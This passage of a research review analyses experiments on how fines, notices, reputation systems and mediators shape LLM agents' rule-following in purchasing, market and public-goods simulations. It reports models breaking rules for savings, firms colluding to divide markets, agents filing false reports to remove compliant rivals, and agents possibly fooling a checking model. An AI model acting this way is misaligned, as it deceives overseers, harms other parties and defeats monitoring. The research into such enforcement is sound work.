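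The models therefore seem to give some weight to the rule itself. Suppose that obeying the rule is worth $3,000 to a model. Without a fine, it complies, since $3,000 exceeds the $2,400 it would save by breaking the rule. A small fine adds $480 to the value of complying, so it should make the model more likely to comply. The model would break the rule only if announcing the fine reduced the value it places on obedience itself to below $1,920.

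Both explanations for the behavior of the parents in Haifa could apply here. The fine may replace an obligation with a price, or it may show the model that the consequences are mild. Another version of the note, which gave the command and said the state would impose no penalty, could have distinguished between these explanations. A model that complies out of duty should still obey, whereas one that complies because the consequences are unknown should stop.

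The results under the permissive wording fit both explanations. That wording creates little sense of duty or fear for a fine to remove, and the small fine raised average compliance from 15% to 34%. Compliance by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 0% to 74%. An agent that weighed only expected gains and losses would comply less than this for an expected fine of $480, so even a weak penalty can signal to some models that a rule matters.

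Changes in wording explain part of the pattern. The neutral note without a fine ended by saying that Legal wanted the company to be aware of the regulation. When the researchers added the fine, they removed that sentence and wrote instead that the company "owes" the fine if audited. The fall from 70% to 45% therefore combines the effects of adding the fine and removing a reminder. The command provides the cleaner comparison because the researchers kept its sentence and added two more. But the addition contained the odds, the amount and the phrase "if we're caught", which encourages the model to think like an offender. The odds and the amount also rise together from level to level, so an operator cannot learn from this study whether to spend more on audits or charge larger fines.

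Small changes in wording can affect compliance as much as any fine. When no fine was mentioned, Grok complied 100% of the time if the state "expects" companies to use certified vendors and 8% of the time if it "recommends" them. If models treat the fine as a price, commercial words for the penalty should also weaken it. With the medium fine and the neutral wording, Gemini complied in 64% of conversations when the note called the payment a fine, 60% for a surcharge, 48% for a penalty, 44% for a fee and 28% for a charge. "Surcharge" sounds at least as commercial as "charge" but produced almost as much compliance as "fine", and with 25 conversations per word, chance can easily move a rate by 20 points. Both points weaken the evidence from the gap between "fine" and "charge", which Okamoto and colleagues emphasise.

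The models' own explanations do not settle the question either. The researchers had another model sort 6,743 replies that broke the rule by whether they acknowledged the rule or presented the choice as an exception, but not by whether they compared the fine with the savings. Because 94.5% of the replies mentioned the rule, an auditor could find most of these violations by reading the replies. This would be harder with four of the models, which did not mention the rule in 11% to 15% of their violations in the basic experiment.

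Okamoto and colleagues advise companies to leave the penalty figures out of the instructions for models such as Gemini and Gemma. This makes sense if the penalty is too small to deter, but with the neutral note, a large fine raised compliance from 40% to 86% for Gemini and from 32% to 92% for Gemma. Operators who can charge a large enough fine should state the rule as a command and publish the fine with it.

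It is harder to predict which models need this care. The researchers divided the models into three trained mainly for safety and nine trained mainly to complete tasks, and reported that the safety group was more reliable. Yet two models in the task group, Nemotron 3 Super and MiniMax M2.7, obeyed the command in every conversation at every level. The paper also describes the training of Gemma and Mistral Small, both in the task group, much as it describes that of Llama 4 Maverick, which is in the safety group. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot show that training caused the difference. A deployer would therefore have to test the particular model it plans to use.

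### News about other offices

The same study tested a small-scale version of a public enforcement record. The employee's message ended with news about the company's Austin office, which had recently placed a similar order. The table gives average compliance under the neutral wording with the small fine.

| News in the message | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Austin used an uncertified vendor, escaped an audit and saved about $2,400 | 30% |
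| Austin used a certified vendor and passed an audit | 71% |
| Austin used an uncertified vendor and had to pay $4,800 | 80% |

Grok's compliance rose from 8% to 92% after it received news of the Austin fine. Most of this improvement could come from telling the models that the fine was larger and audits more common than their instructions stated, rather than from showing them a punishment carried out. The news gave a figure twice as large as the $2,400 in Penny's instructions, and added that Legal said to keep the case in mind. When the instructions themselves stated a fine of $4,800 and called an audit "possible", average compliance was 84% without any news, and Grok reached 83%.

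News of a clean audit raised average compliance from 45% to 71%, even though it reported no punishment and no figure. This supports the theoretical advice that operators should publish inspections that found nothing. The message also said that Legal was happy, so approval may account for some of the effect.

Signs of disapproval also influenced the models. A note that local groups had criticised companies without certified suppliers raised Grok's compliance under the small fine from 8% to 68%. Grok may have been protecting the company's reputation, so shame is not needed to explain the increase. The note also shows that the certificate is what people care about, which is less clear from the neutral description of the regulation.

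### Orders that outweigh the fine

A deployer can weaken an announced penalty by adding its own instructions. Okamoto and colleagues tested a company board policy that made low costs the top priority. Departments had to count fines as a cost, but could not let them override savings when the expected fine was less than the extra price of complying. With the large fine of $7,200 and an extra price of $2,400, this policy favours compliance if audits flag more than one purchase in three. The note described an audit as "likely", yet Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok, Gemini and Gemma chose a certified vendor in at most 4% of conversations, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in 88%.

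These five models were told exactly which comparison to make but still chose the option it ruled out. They may have responded only to the phrase "top operational priority". When a manager authorised any vendor and promised to deal with compliance questions, Grok, Gemini and Gemma never complied at any level of the fine. The operators of a quota could face the same problem, because they can publish a penalty but the deployer writes the agent's instructions. Charging the deployer gives it a reason to write better instructions.

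Urgency had an even wider effect. When the employee said that seven or eight days was too long to wait, no model complied more than 9% of the time with the neutral wording and small fine. Adding an instruction to obey the law regardless of what a user requests brought Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100%, but no other model exceeded 45%. The test is somewhat unfair, because the employee had ruled out both certified vendors, leaving Penny no compliant way to meet the request. The compliance rates also leave out conversations in which the model named no vendor, so a model that told the employee to look for a faster certified vendor would not have counted as complying.

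### A market with warnings, fines and suspensions

The experiment in *Institutional AI* charged the models penalties during a repeated game. It recreates a market from a study by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms run by language models sell the same two products. Each firm has a cost advantage in a different product. In every round the firms choose how much of each product to make, and prices fall as total output rises. The firms cannot communicate, but each can concentrate on the product it makes more cheaply and leave the other to its rival, which replaces competition with a monopoly in each product.

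The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. They ran each pair 15 times under each of three regimes, for 90 runs per regime. In the first, the firms maximised their long-run profit. In the second, every prompt also contained a ban on collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, with a warning that the firms' decisions might be monitored. The third replaced the ban with an enforcement system.

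A public file defines that system. It lists every status that a firm can have, every permitted move from one status to another, the fines, and the ways back to good standing. The enforcement program can take only the steps in the file, and it records each one in the permanent log. The trigger is a separate program that compares public market data with fixed thresholds. It looks for firms that change output in the same direction at once, outputs that stay unusually similar, products dominated by one firm, and firms that specialise heavily. The response then escalates:

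| Status | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A notice without a charge | The warning expires |
| Fined | A fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and at least $200 | Clean rounds restore standing or earn credits that reduce the fine by one level |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |

The fines look large enough to deter collusion in this market. In the study by Lin and colleagues, the price of a product was 100 minus half its total output, and a unit cost a firm $40 or $50 to make. Each firm earns about $1,444 a round if both compete and $1,800 if each sells only the product it makes at lower cost, so dividing the market gains a firm $356. A 35% fine takes $630. By the deterrence inequality, that is enough if the firm pays it in at least 56% of the rounds in which it colludes. The threshold is 26% for a 75%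 fine and 20% for a 100% fine.

The researchers scored collusion on a scale from 0 to 4, based on how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the competitive level.

| Outcome | No governance | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |

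Enforcement reduced the average score in all six pairs of models. The written ban had no consistent effect. It reduced the score from 3.2 to 2.4 for two copies of Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.9 to 3.6 for two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

This is good evidence that the whole package changed the firms' behaviour, but it can't show which part was responsible. Firms under enforcement paid fines and received a notice every round. The notice gave their status, the kinds of behaviour under review, the other firm's status and the steps towards recovery. For a firm under review, it included an explicit instruction to diversify across products. A firm may have changed course because the fine made collusion unprofitable, or because it was following the instructions in the notice. While choosing the settings, the researchers varied one they call "fine salience", but they compared the three regimes using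 a single fixed version.

The trigger and the collusion score both measure specialisation and concentration, so a firm that follows the advice to diversify automatically improves its score. That would be a real improvement if customers also paid less. Total profits were 16% lower than with no governance, but the fines could explain part of the difference, and the main results do not include prices. The paper warns that firms may learn to satisfy fixed thresholds without competing. An independent measure, such as the prices customers paid, would be a better test.

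Over the 90 runs, the system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, nearly five fines per run. It suspended firms only 12 times and refused another 244 suspensions because the evidence of coordination had not lasted long enough. In theory, an effective threat is rarely carried out, but 81 of the 90 runs included at least one warning or sanction, and in those runs the first took effect around the fifth round. The other nine runs are weak evidence that the threat alone worked, since ten of the 90 ungoverned runs also ended with only mild collusion. It is hard to say how many of the 427 fines were mistakes, because the trigger identifies a pattern in the market and no independent record shows which firms meant to collude.

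The rule file is public, but the firms did not see all of it in their prompts. The printed notices list the kinds of evidence but not the thresholds. A firm already paying a fine is shown a rate, while a firm under review is told only that penalties may follow. The firms were therefore told that penalties existed, but may have learned how large they were by being fined.

### Why one written rule worked and another failed

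*Institutional AI* concludes that a written prohibition does not bind models pursuing profit. The purchasing study seems to contradict this, since a command without a fine achieved 98% compliance, but compliance with its rule was much easier to check. Penny could do so by reading one word in a list of vendors, while a firm in the market had to recognise that its output over many rounds amounted to dividing the market, even though a competitive firm also makes more of the product it can make cheaply.

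The written ban also gave firms conflicting instructions. It forbade them to specialise and leave other products to competitors, then told them to choose the quantities that maximised their own profit. A firm that learned from experience that specialising was profitable could have specialised to follow the second instruction. Penny had no such experience, because each conversation contained a single purchase.

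The information in the notices may well explain at least part of the improvement, then. The NormGym results also suggest this, since GPT-5.6 Sol did much better once it knew the norm. If a rule is hard to recognise from a single action, the operator should therefore tell agents when their behaviour begins to count as a breach, before spending much on larger fines.

### A punishment stage that brought no gain

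If the information matters, punishment without much information should have little effect. Teo (2026) found roughly this in a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Level-k players reason a fixed number of steps about one another. A level-0 player ignores the others, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on.

Teo had groups of language models play a public-goods game with and without a punishment stage, the same game that Herrmann and colleagues ran in 16 cities. All the models were from Qwen 2.5, an older open family, and had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. The table shows the average contribution, out of 20 tokens, in the last round.

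| Model size (billions of parameters) | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

In experiments with people, the option to punish typically raises last-round contributions by about 12 tokens. With language models, it lowered them slightly at every model size. This is partly because people contribute less and less over the game when there is no punishment, and punishment stops this decline. The models' contributions mostly stayed level or rose, so there was less of a decline to prevent. Some models also punished generous players more than selfish ones.

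Teo argues that the models choose a level of cooperation when they recognise the type of game and then hardly revise it. In a separate test, the largest model contributed roughly half a token more for each extra token it was told the others would contribute. It also contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. But when it was told that a round was the last, it contributed its usual amount in nearly every setting, although nobody could respond afterwards. These models reacted to some facts in the prompt but drew few conclusions from the course of the game. If that is right, a punishment they must learn from experience would affect them less than one described in the prompt. Teo notes that stronger models in another study did defect in the last round, so the finding may not apply to current agents.

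The draft also tested whether the name of the sanction mattered, by calling the same deduction a punishment, a deduction, a fee or points. Contributions showed no consistent order across the labels. They were lower with "fee" than with "punishment" at three of the four sizes tested, which fits the price reading, but the neutral word "points" had the same pattern. The printed prompts also use the label only when a model has to assign the sanction, so the players deciding how much to contribute would not have seen it. The test is therefore a poor check on the results for Gemini, which read the word "charge" or "fine" before it chose a vendor.

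### Charges that models do not know about

Teo states that the appendix reproduces every prompt exactly, but none of the contribution prompts mentions a punishment stage. If the appendix is complete, the models chose how much to contribute without being told that others could punish them. The experiment would then have accidentally tested unannounced punishment, and it would be unsurprising that punishment had no effect. Some penalties may also never have been applied, because the program recorded any reply it could not read as zero points. Teo did not test a version that clearly announced the punishment, so the draft cannot show how much an announcement would have helped.

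The market experiment could separate the effect of notices from the effect of fines by adding two regimes. In one, firms would receive the same notices but pay no fines. In the other, the program would deduct the same fines from their profits without notice. If notices alone reduced collusion as much as the full system, the firms were responding to information or to a threat they believed. If fines alone did as well, the firms were learning from their profits, and the operators could stop writing notices. If collusion fell substantially only when notices and fines were combined, that would suggest that firms need the notice to understand the fine and don't take notices seriously unless they are fined.

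Even less is known about what happens when enforcement stops. Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, a study of traffic rules in a simulated town, note that none of the earlier work they review tests whether agents keep complying after enforcement is withdrawn partway through a simulation. Their own experiment comes closest to such a test. Pedestrians controlled by language models fled a fire while officers supervised two intersections. The next day, with the fire out, two of the pedestrians passed through the same intersection and broke the rules 4% to 9% of the time, about as often as in a version that never had officers. Yehia and colleagues conclude that the officers' influence did not last, although elsewhere they describe it as persisting. The results don't show which claim is right, because pedestrians rarely broke the rules on a day without a fire, whatever had happened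 before.

In another comparison from the same study, GPT-4o agents without the paper's special decision modules were running late and saw other pedestrians jaywalk. They copied them 58% of the time on a day with no officer and 42% of the time the next day, when an officer stood by without giving instructions. This is modest evidence that a model responds to a sign of enforcement without a stated penalty. But the comparison tests an officer's arrival rather than departure, nobody paid a fine, and the drop could partly reflect the second day itself.

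A proper test of withdrawing a penalty needs agents that remember the earlier enforcement. Penny remembers nothing from previous conversations, so removing the fine from its instructions would only recreate the version without a fine. The firms in the market keep written plans and observations from round to round, which could preserve either a habit of diversifying or the discovery that fines are no longer charged. Researchers could stop the fines halfway through a run and tell only some of the firms. If the informed firms returned to collusion while the others continued to compete, this would show that the expectation of fines had been maintaining the convention.

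## Experiments in which language models run the enforcement

Operators who can't watch every host may want agents to help enforce conventions by reporting breaches, voting on penalties or paying to punish. This reduces the monitoring operators have to do, but only if agents are willing to take part and don't use these powers against compliant rivals.

### Choosing to live under sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language models would choose to join a group with sanctions. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public-goods game. At the start of each round, every agent joined one of two groups and received 20 tokens. Contributions to a group's common pool were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members. One group had no sanctions, while members of the other could then spend up to 20 further tokens on rewarding or punishing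 each other. Each reward token gave its target 1 token, and each punishment token took away 3.

In a 2006 experiment with the same choice, people moved steadily into the sanctioning group. The table compares them with the models. A free rider is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Chose the sanctioning group | Average contribution | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% (final rounds) | 18.3 | Close to 0% at the end |
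| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 14.9 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70% | 12.6 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 48% | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 43% | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 69% |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Most of them avoided the sanctioning group more often than the other models did, and three of the five often contributed almost nothing. A calculating agent should behave this way when breaches carry no penalty. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that the group without sanctions could not enforce contributions, so contributing nothing would maximise its payoff.

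Not every model fits the division between reasoning and non-reasoning models. At medium reasoning effort, o3-mini always joined the sanctioning group and never free-rode, while GPT-4o-mini, a non-reasoning model, stayed out of the group in four rounds out of ten. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may choose differently.

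Models that joined the sanctioning group also used it differently from people. People assigned 1.66 punishments for every reward, while no model assigned more than 0.88, and GPT-4o assigned almost none. Rewards only move tokens between members, whereas each punishment token destroys four. Without any punishment, Llama's contributions would have earned its agents about 51 tokens a round. They earned 46.8, less than the 48.1 that GPT-4o's agents earned, although they contributed five tokens more. The gap of about four tokens between 51 and 46.8 is roughly what one punishment token per agent per round would destroy.

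### Rules that agents write for themselves

Agents might accept sanctions more readily if they wrote them themselves. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) compared rules that agents wrote for themselves with rules found by an outside search. Six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B played a public-goods game, a trading game and a game of gathering resources on a grid. In the deliberation condition, they began without rules, and every ten turns each could propose up to two amendments, which needed a majority vote to pass. In the other condition, the agents had to play under the best set of rules found beforehand by a program that repeatedly rewrote and tested rule sets.

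The search produced three short rules for the public-goods game. Agents had to contribute all 10 tokens every round, announce that they would do so, and spend one token punishing somebody who had contributed less. In 30 deliberation runs, no group of agents adopted a rule requiring punishment. Niranjani and colleagues infer that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members.

Their appendix supports a narrower conclusion, that the agents never adopted a rule requiring one agent to give up something to punish another. In 29 of the 30 runs the agents did adopt penalties, such as a 5% cut in the resources of a member that contributed too little. They left these penalties to an overseer, but the simulation's overseer never applied them.

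The table gives the average score, which combines wealth, survival and conflict, in the public-goods game. The multiplier is the factor by which the shared pool grows before the players divide it.

| Multiplier | No rules | Agents' own rules | Rules found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the search's advantage at a multiplier of 1.5 to the punishment rule, but their own figures count against this. The overseer removes the poorest player every ten rounds, and under that schedule, players that always contribute everything score exactly 0.475. The agents under the evolved rules came very close to that score, so there was almost nobody to punish. The appendix also defines conflict as spending on punishment and reports none in any public-goods run. The threat of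 punishment may have made the agents contribute, or they may have been obeying the instruction to contribute 10 tokens. A run without the punishment rule would distinguish these explanations.

The search had found its rules with the multiplier set to 1.5. At 0.75, every token contributed leaves the group poorer, but the agents kept contributing because the rules required it. Agents that wrote their own rules knew the actual multiplier and did better. An operator who imposes a rule therefore needs a way to notice when it has become harmful, because obedient agents may keep following it. Neither method helped in the trading game, where the best move depends on what each partner privately wants.

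### Reports that remove rivals

Reporting is the cheapest way for agents to take part in enforcement. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, by Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt, tests what happens when some agents have a reason to lie. It uses three simulated environments, each lasting 15 rounds:

- **Social media marketing.** Between 16 and 64 agents each advertise a product. In every round, 64 simulated users vote for their favourite post, and an agent's reward is its number of votes. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising standards, forbid deceptive claims among other things.
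- **Chatbot competition.** Agents answer the same user's request in pairs, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The rules come from OpenAI's policies.
- **Fishing.** Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each can take up to 100 a round, and the fishery collapses if fewer than 100 fish remain. The rules come from a United Nations code on responsible fishing.

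Half the agents in each population were good and half were bad. The researchers made some of the bad agents by training them on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. Earlier research had found that such training makes models misbehave more widely. They gave the other bad agents hostile instructions in three versions. The mildest was to win at all costs, the second included a hint that the agent could use enforcement to eliminate competitors, and the most explicit was to file reports for that purpose.

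Under the simplest mechanism, where any report removes its target, a false report is as profitable as a true one in the first two environments. If 16 marketing agents share 64 votes, they average 4 each. Removing any one of them raises the others' average to about 4.3, whether or not the removed agent broke a rule. Agents pay nothing to report, so they have an incentive to report too much, the reverse of second-order free-riding, in which agents leave enforcement to others.

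The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code filed many false reports in these two environments, and the mechanism removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Some wrote in their reasoning that they were reporting an agent because it sold a similar product. In the fishing environment their reports were mostly accurate, probably because removing a heavy harvester leaves more fish than removing a moderate one. Agents instructed to win at all costs were less selective, and their false reports removed most of the agents there within three rounds.

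Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern in a second model, GPT-OSS-120B. They found no sign that agents lied more when they had more competitors. The amount of lying is less certain, because a report counted as false if an automated judge had not flagged its target, and that judge missed violations. In the chatbot environment, a stronger judge found violations by 28% of the agents that the first had cleared, so some of the "false" reports were probably true. The chatbot agents' instructions may also have suggested the tactic, because one sentence told them to think about both their leaderboard position and whether to report their last opponent. The marketing environment's instructions had no such sentence, so its results are better evidence that the agents found the tactic themselves.

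### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt tested four improvements on removing every reported agent. The five mechanisms differ in how much evidence they require and in what happens to an agent whose report turns out to be wrong:

1. **Naive.** Any report removes its target.
2. **Checked.** A small language model reads the target's actions from the last three rounds, along with the reporter's reason, and the system removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation. An agent whose report fails can file another one in the next round.
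3. **Backfire.** The system makes the same check but removes the reporter if the report fails.
4. **RepVote.** Every agent has a reputation based on its past reports. A report adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score, and the system checks the target only when that score reaches 2/3, which is also the reputation of a new agent. After the check, it updates the reporters' reputations and resets the score.
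5. **EscRepVote.** This works like RepVote, but every further false report carries more weight in the reporter's reputation than the one before.

In RepVote, an agent with v confirmed and f rejected reports has the reputation

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f)

The 2 and the 3 come from a starting assumption equivalent to two confirmed reports and one rejected. An agent with two confirmed and two rejected reports has a reputation of 4/7, or 0.57. EscRepVote counts the first rejected report as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on. Its formula is

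(2 + v)/(3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f))

The same agent's two rejected reports now count as 9, so its reputation is 4/14, or 0.29. Its next two reports against the same target would be enough to trigger a check under RepVote, but it would need three under EscRepVote.

The escalation prevents an agent from hiding occasional lies among honest reports. The table compares this escalation with equal weights and with a rule that counts every rejected report as 3.

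| Quantity | Equal weights | Every rejection counts as 3 | Escalating weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation after two confirmed and two rejected reports | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Confirmed reports that offset two rejections | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| Most lies an agent can include in 300 reports without falling below 2/3 | 100 | 42 | 9 |

The same arithmetic also lowers the reputation of honest agents. If an agent makes one mistake in every 20 reports, its reputation falls below 2/3 after slightly more than 100 reports and then keeps falling towards zero, because EscRepVote never discards a rejection. The simulations ended after 15 rounds, too early for this problem to appear. In a network that runs for months, old rejections would have to expire, just as old flags must.

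Ye and Steinhardt measured how well each mechanism separated violators from compliant agents. They plotted the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed, and divided the area under that curve by the area that random removal would give, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. They tested four kinds of bad agent in three environments, for a total of 12 settings with eight runs in each. The first three columns of figures are for the agents trained on bad advice and insecure code.

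| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest score in 12 settings | Settings ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 2 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 5 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and its worst score was well above chance. Backfire came first more often, mainly against agents told or encouraged to abuse reports, because every lie gave it a chance to remove a liar. But it also removed good agents for honest mistakes and checker errors, which made it worse than random removal in the chatbot setting. An operator might choose Backfire if they know that most bad reports are deliberate, but EscRepVote would be safer otherwise.

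EscRepVote also used up to 37% less of the checking model's capacity than Checked in eight of the twelve settings, but up to 71% more in the other four. Small differences in score are not a reliable basis for choosing between mechanisms. When the researchers repeated some settings with four runs instead of eight, EscRepVote's score for marketing rose from 2.76 to 3.40.

These results provide little evidence about deterrence, because the agents did not know about the penalties for lying. Their instructions warned only that a report might get its target banned, and the agents never saw their own reputations or learned which reports the system had rejected. EscRepVote therefore worked by ignoring liars. Telling agents about the reputation loss might also have reduced lying, but it could discourage honest reports too, especially under Backfire, where agents are safe from a mistaken checker only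 if they stay silent.

Ye and Steinhardt note that a sophisticated agent could try to fool the checking model directly, which their bad agents did not attempt. They tested removal as the only penalty, and suggest slower service or temporary suspension as milder ones. In an open network, new identities that are easy to create would be another weakness, since an agent with a reputation of 0.29 could register again and start at 0.67.

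If the operators of the quota checked reports against their logs, they would fail to confirm three out of four truthful reports, because the logs show only a quarter of breaches. If they counted these unconfirmed reports as false, an honest agent's reputation would fall to about 0.14 after four reports. They should lower a reporter's standing only when the logs show that the accused agent complied, and otherwise leave it unchanged.

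### Returning the catch

In all five mechanisms, the only response is to remove an agent. *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a study of a simulated fishery, suggests that a group sharing a resource may do better to undo the breach instead. Language models that normally cooperated shared the fishery with a single greedy outsider, and the fish stock fell to zero within two or three rounds despite social pressure. The agents were then allowed to vote on sanctions, and a majority vote immediately returned the sanctioned agent's catch to the pool. This improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models, with eight random seeds. Expelling the outsider or returning the catch later worked less well.

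An example shows why timing matters so much. Suppose a lake can hold 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left after each month's fishing double, up to that limit. Five agents take 10 tonnes each per month and leave 50, which grow back to 100. One month, an outsider takes another 40 tonnes, so only 10 remain.

| Response | What happens to the stock |
|---|---|
| Return the 40 tonnes at once | The remaining 50 tonnes grow back to 100 by the next month |
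| Return them a month later | The stock reaches 60, and the usual catch of 50 leaves only 10 again |
| Expel the outsider without returning the catch | The stock takes four months to reach 100, even if nobody fishes |

Expulsion prevents the next breach but leaves the damage from this one, which grows because the missing fish would have reproduced. Restitution puts the fish back and also removes the profit. If the group notices every excess catch and returns all of it, the outsider gains nothing by overfishing, so the deterrence inequality requires no additional penalty. This depends on near-perfect detection, so the operators of the quota, who detect only one breach in four, would need the fine of 12 units as well as restitution.

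Restitution also requires something that can be returned. A simulation can put fish back in the lake, but a real boat cannot return its catch alive. Operators who enforce a quota cannot take back a request that a server has already answered, but they can deduct it from the agent's next allowance and give that capacity to the users who had to wait.

The vote also requires that most voters are honest and can recognise the culprit. One outsider among cooperative agents cannot win a vote, but in populations like Ye and Steinhardt's, where half the agents are bad, a few mistaken votes could return a compliant agent's catch to the pool. The study also found that two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone. Unlike conversation, the formal vote doesn't depend on the outsider being open to persuasion.

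### Eight versions of a market

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) compared penalties with several alternatives in the same market. Eighteen agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. Producing a unit of a good lowered an agent's utility by 1, and consuming a unit it needed raised its utility by 3. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or defect by taking the goods and sending nothing back. The agents could talk freely, and each remembered how its partners had behaved. Ng and Shen instructed the agents to care only about their own utility.

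The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight conditions. The researchers added programs that always defected, 4 after round 50, another 4 after round 100 and 8 more after round 150, when they made up nearly half the population. The conditions were:

- **Communication only.** No formal mechanism.
- **Public reputation.** Everyone saw a score based on each agent's completed and broken trades.
- **Contracts.** Two agents could sign an agreement that made a party pay 6 units if it failed to deliver.
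- **Mediation.** Agents could hand a trade over to a neutral program. If both did so, it carried out the exchange and neither could defect. If only one did, the program followed a rule that the agents had voted for at the start.
- **Governance.** An automatic regulator issued warnings, fines of 2 to 6 units and three-round suspensions, adapted from the enforcement system in the *Institutional AI* market experiment.
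- **Network rewiring.** Agents could break links with defectors and request new partners.
- **Costly sanctions.** An agent could anonymously give up 1 unit to take 3 from another.
- **Complaints.** A victim could pay 1 unit to file a complaint. A guilty defendant paid 5, of which the victim received 3, and a false complaint led to a fine of 2.

The table gives the average utility of the honest agents, added up over the rounds.

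| Condition | First 50 rounds, without defecting programs | Last 50 rounds | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

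Mediation did best, producing 29% more utility than communication alone. Agents used it for 58% of trades. Since it was free, an honest agent lost nothing by asking for it, and a refusal suggested that the partner planned to defect. Governance raised total utility by only about 7% over communication alone but spread the gains more evenly than mediation did.

Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for costly sanctions to second-order free-riding. But if agents had never sanctioned anyone, the market should have done as well as it did with communication alone, and it did far worse even before the defecting programs arrived. Either the agents did punish one another, which destroys 4 units for every unit spent, or something else about the condition disrupted trade. Misdirected punishment, such as the punishment of cooperators seen in some experiments with people, would fit. The explanation for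 complaints, that the fee and the risk of a fine put agents off, is also doubtful, because a justified complaint left the victim 2 units better off and a calculating agent should have filed it.

The failure of contracts is easier to explain, because agents completed only 2,717 trades under them, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk. They rejected 723 contracts and let another 725 expire. In 21% of the contracts that came due, one party broke the agreement. The penalty for a breach was twice the value of a consumed unit, so few of these breaches can have been profitable. Some agents may have been unable to deliver, because a fifth of stored goods spoiled each round.

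The ranking is provisional because the researchers ran each condition once. In further runs of mediation, they replaced the simple defectors with language models given hostile instructions, which they improved over six versions. The strongest version combined trade offers meant to waste honest agents' time with messages that mixed true facts about past trades and unprovable claims about partners' motives. It reduced honest agents' utility by 13%, while the weakest version raised it by 14%, apparently because the hostile models were useful trading partners. Some or all of either change could be due to chance, as could the gap between mediation and network rewiring, which is about the same size.

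Ng and Shen conclude that mediation is robust, which they define as keeping honest agents' utility positive under attack, relative to a market without a mechanism under the same attack. They did not test the market without a mechanism against the hostile language models, so they lack the comparison their definition requires. Honest agents' utility did stay positive throughout, and they could still trade safely with one another through the mediator.

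*CoopEval* (2026) used simpler games. According to Ng and Shen, it tested repeated play, reputation, contracts and mediation on six families of language models in four social dilemmas. All the models defected without a mechanism, and contracts and mediation worked best. The two studies' results therefore agree on mediation but differ on contracts. A likely reason for the difference is that a contract in an abstract game settles one defined choice, whereas agents in the market had to propose, review, sign and fulfil a new contract for each exchange of perishable goods.

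Their results also seem to conflict on what happens without a mechanism, since the market with communication alone outperformed four of the seven mechanisms. But the market's agents met the same partners repeatedly and could refuse to deal with those that had cheated them, so in *CoopEval*'s terms they already had repetition and a private form of reputation. Formal enforcement can add less where agents can protect themselves this way.

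### When an alternative works better than a penalty

The mediator in the market charged nothing, which a real one could rarely afford. Suppose an agent produces a unit for 1 and exchanges it for a unit worth 3, and its partner defects with probability x. The agent expects 3(1 − x) − 1, or 2 − 3x, from an unprotected trade. A mediated trade gives it 2 minus the fee, so it should use the mediator if

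fee < 3x

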